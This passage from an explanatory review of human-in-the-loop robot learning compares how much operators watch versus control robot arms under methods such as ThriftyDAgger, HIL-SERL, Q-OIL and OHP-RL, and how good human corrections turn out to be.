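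The comparison looks different when one person trains one robot. Over 10,000 steps, the person took control 84 times with ThriftyDAgger and 124 times with HG-DAgger, but controlled the robot for 4,153 steps with ThriftyDAgger and only 1,705 with HG-DAgger. By the formula above, ThriftyDAgger is less work for the person only if each switch counts as more than about 61 steps of control. The formula leaves out watching, though, and the HG-DAgger supervisor also had to watch the other 8,295 steps. The ThriftyDAgger robot later succeeded without help in 73% of tests, compared with 57% for HG-DAgger, perhaps because it had received more than twice as many human actions.

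### Timing every takeover

In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a window panel into an opening with 2 millimetres to spare on each side. An operator took over when the panel jammed or seemed about to. The researchers recorded the time of every takeover to measure the supervision burden.

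Over three hours of training with the new method, the operator controlled the arm for 12 minutes when the panel started on a rack and 15 minutes when it started on the ground. With HIL-SERL, which was used in many of the trials on real arms, the operator controlled the arm for 20 and 26 minutes. The new method had a 100% success rate on both tasks, compared with 92% and 82% for HIL-SERL.

But if the operator watched throughout, both methods took 180 minutes of supervision. On the rack task, the 8 minutes saved cut takeover time by 40% but did not reduce the time the operator spent watching.

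An operator who could leave once the robot was reliable would save much more time, but the takeover records suggest that the operator on the rack task couldn't have left as soon as the robot reached 95% success. The new method reached that rate after about half an hour and HIL-SERL never did, so leaving then would have meant 30 minutes of supervision against 180. Jin and colleagues report that the operator's share of control fell from about 25% to nearly zero in the first half hour. If it was never above 25%, takeovers in that half hour lasted at most 7.5 minutes, so at least 4.5 of the 12 minutes of takeovers came later.

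The 12 minutes also exclude the time the operator spent recording 50 demonstrations beforehand. At half a minute each, the demonstrations would have taken 25 minutes, about twice as long as the takeovers.

The gap between time spent watching and time spent in control can be far larger when programs provide most of the help. In Lin and colleagues' 131-minute UniIntervene++ run, human control lasted only 24 seconds, but a person stayed as a safety backstop. If that person watched throughout, they spent more than 300 times as long watching as the human control lasted.

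### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined human supervisors' corrections in *Q-OIL*. Eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks with HIL-SERL. They watched the arm from two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs totaled about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

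To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and estimated the value $Q^*(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following that policy. The only reward came from completing the task, so if the reference policy needs $n$ steps to finish after an action, the action's value is about $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that leaves 50 steps has a value of 0.61, and one that leaves 60 has 0.55. One action counts as better than another if its value is higher, meaning the reference policy could finish sooner after it.

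By this measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The low end of that range is only slightly better than choosing between the two actions at random.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared interventions with demonstrations, by dividing the number of steps left after the human's action by the number left after the best action:

$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}.$$

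The average was 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for interventions, and interventions were worse for every participant. One likely reason is that a demonstrator chooses how to approach an object, while someone who intervenes has to start from wherever the robot got stuck.

The average ratio of 3.16 concerns single actions, so it doesn't mean that people take three times as long as necessary. One step in the wrong direction usually adds about two steps, one away and one back, so with 40 steps to go the ratio would be only 1.05. An average above 3 probably comes from states close to the goal, serious mistakes such as dropping the object, or errors in the learned values.

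Scoring whole takeovers avoids part of this problem. The score is the reduction in remaining steps divided by the length of the takeover, so a score of 1 matches the pace of the reference policy. If a takeover lasts 20 steps and reduces the remaining distance from 60 steps to 50, it scores 0.5. In the study, 83% of takeovers scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning the robot ended up farther from the goal than when the person took over.

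Some of those takeovers may still have been sensible. Backing away from an obstacle scores below zero even if it prevents a collision, because $Q^*$ measures only progress towards completing the task. A person may have been following a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the reference policy grasps it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues cite such differences in strategy to explain why the robots' final policies often disagreed with the human corrections.

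The study therefore can't test the assumption, common in theoretical work on asking for help, that the mentor is always safe, but it gives good reason not to treat every correction as the right answer. HG-DAgger does so by copying the human's actions, and Proxy Value Propagation, the method from the driving experiments, does so by giving them all the highest possible value.

People also tended to take over after progress had stalled for several steps, rather than after a single bad action. The study's protocol may partly explain this, because participants intervened when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. A supervisor who waits for progress to stall will intervene too late in tasks where one wrong step is catastrophic.

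### Learning from imperfect corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a suggestion of where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less and the robot learns mainly from the task reward.

The bonus could easily teach the robot to get stuck. In ordinary reinforcement learning, value spreads back to earlier steps, so the mistakes that led to a takeover would gain value too. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. The first includes the bonus and guides the policy, but its estimate of all later rewards comes from the second, which never includes the bonus.

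In one test, two real robot arms had to pick up a bottle and put it in the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of test episodes, while a method combining imitation with reinforcement learning never completed the task. The number of takeovers during training fell 53%, from 36 to 17, but the share of steps under human control fell only 28%, from 25.2% to 18.1%. Takeovers with Q-OIL were longer on average, so counting them overstates the reduction in human effort.

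Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a correction as a preference for the human's action over the one the robot proposed. Their method moves the policy towards the human's action and away from the rejected one. A second network, the gate, sets the strength of this push in each state. During training, its target in states where the person intervened is

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(s,a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{robot}}))}}.$$

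The robot's action in this formula comes from its current policy, so the person's influence weakens as the robot catches up, but it doesn't disappear. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73, and it is 0.5 when the two actions are equally good. The gate also depends on the robot's own value estimates, which may be wrong early in training, when the robot needs the most help.

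Mo and colleagues tested how much the precision of corrections matters when a real robot arm learns to move a sandbag. The operator normally brought the arm back close to a good path, but in a second version only moved it away from danger. Success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% with SILRI, a method that partly imitates the operator's actions. A supervisor who only keeps the robot safe teaches it less about the task, but how much less depends heavily on how the robot uses the corrections.

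### What a few trained operators can show

Eight participants are enough to support the claim that interventions tend to be worse than demonstrations. If the two were equally good, interventions would be worse for all eight people in only one of 256 such studies, on average. But even when all eight people show the same pattern, up to 31% of similar operators could show the opposite, at 95% confidence. These participants also knew how to operate robots remotely, so the results may not hold for beginners.

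A study with a single operator cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the operator. Jin and colleagues had the same operator do the demonstrations and all the takeovers, and they reported one training session per method. On the rack task, their operator controlled the robot 1.7 times as long with HIL-SERL as with the new method. In the papers on UniIntervene and its successor, the operator's share of control with HIL-SERL on the same task differed by a factor of two, although the method had not changed.

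Jin and colleagues explain that they didn't repeat the sessions because the operator's fatigue and habits would change from one to the next. Those changes can affect the results just as much when each method gets only one session. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by having several operators each use both methods in a random order.

Simulated supervisors would make these studies much easier to repeat, but they have to behave like people. Teegavarapu and colleagues built one that is more likely to take over when progress stalls. Tests with it ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with four human supervisors. Tests with simulated supervisors that reacted to single bad actions or took over at random did not. It was much worse at predicting individual takeovers. Only about 18% of the takeovers it predicted matched a real one, and it missed about 39% of the real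 ones. It could help researchers choose which methods to test with people, but it can't measure how tired those people get or which dangers they overlook.
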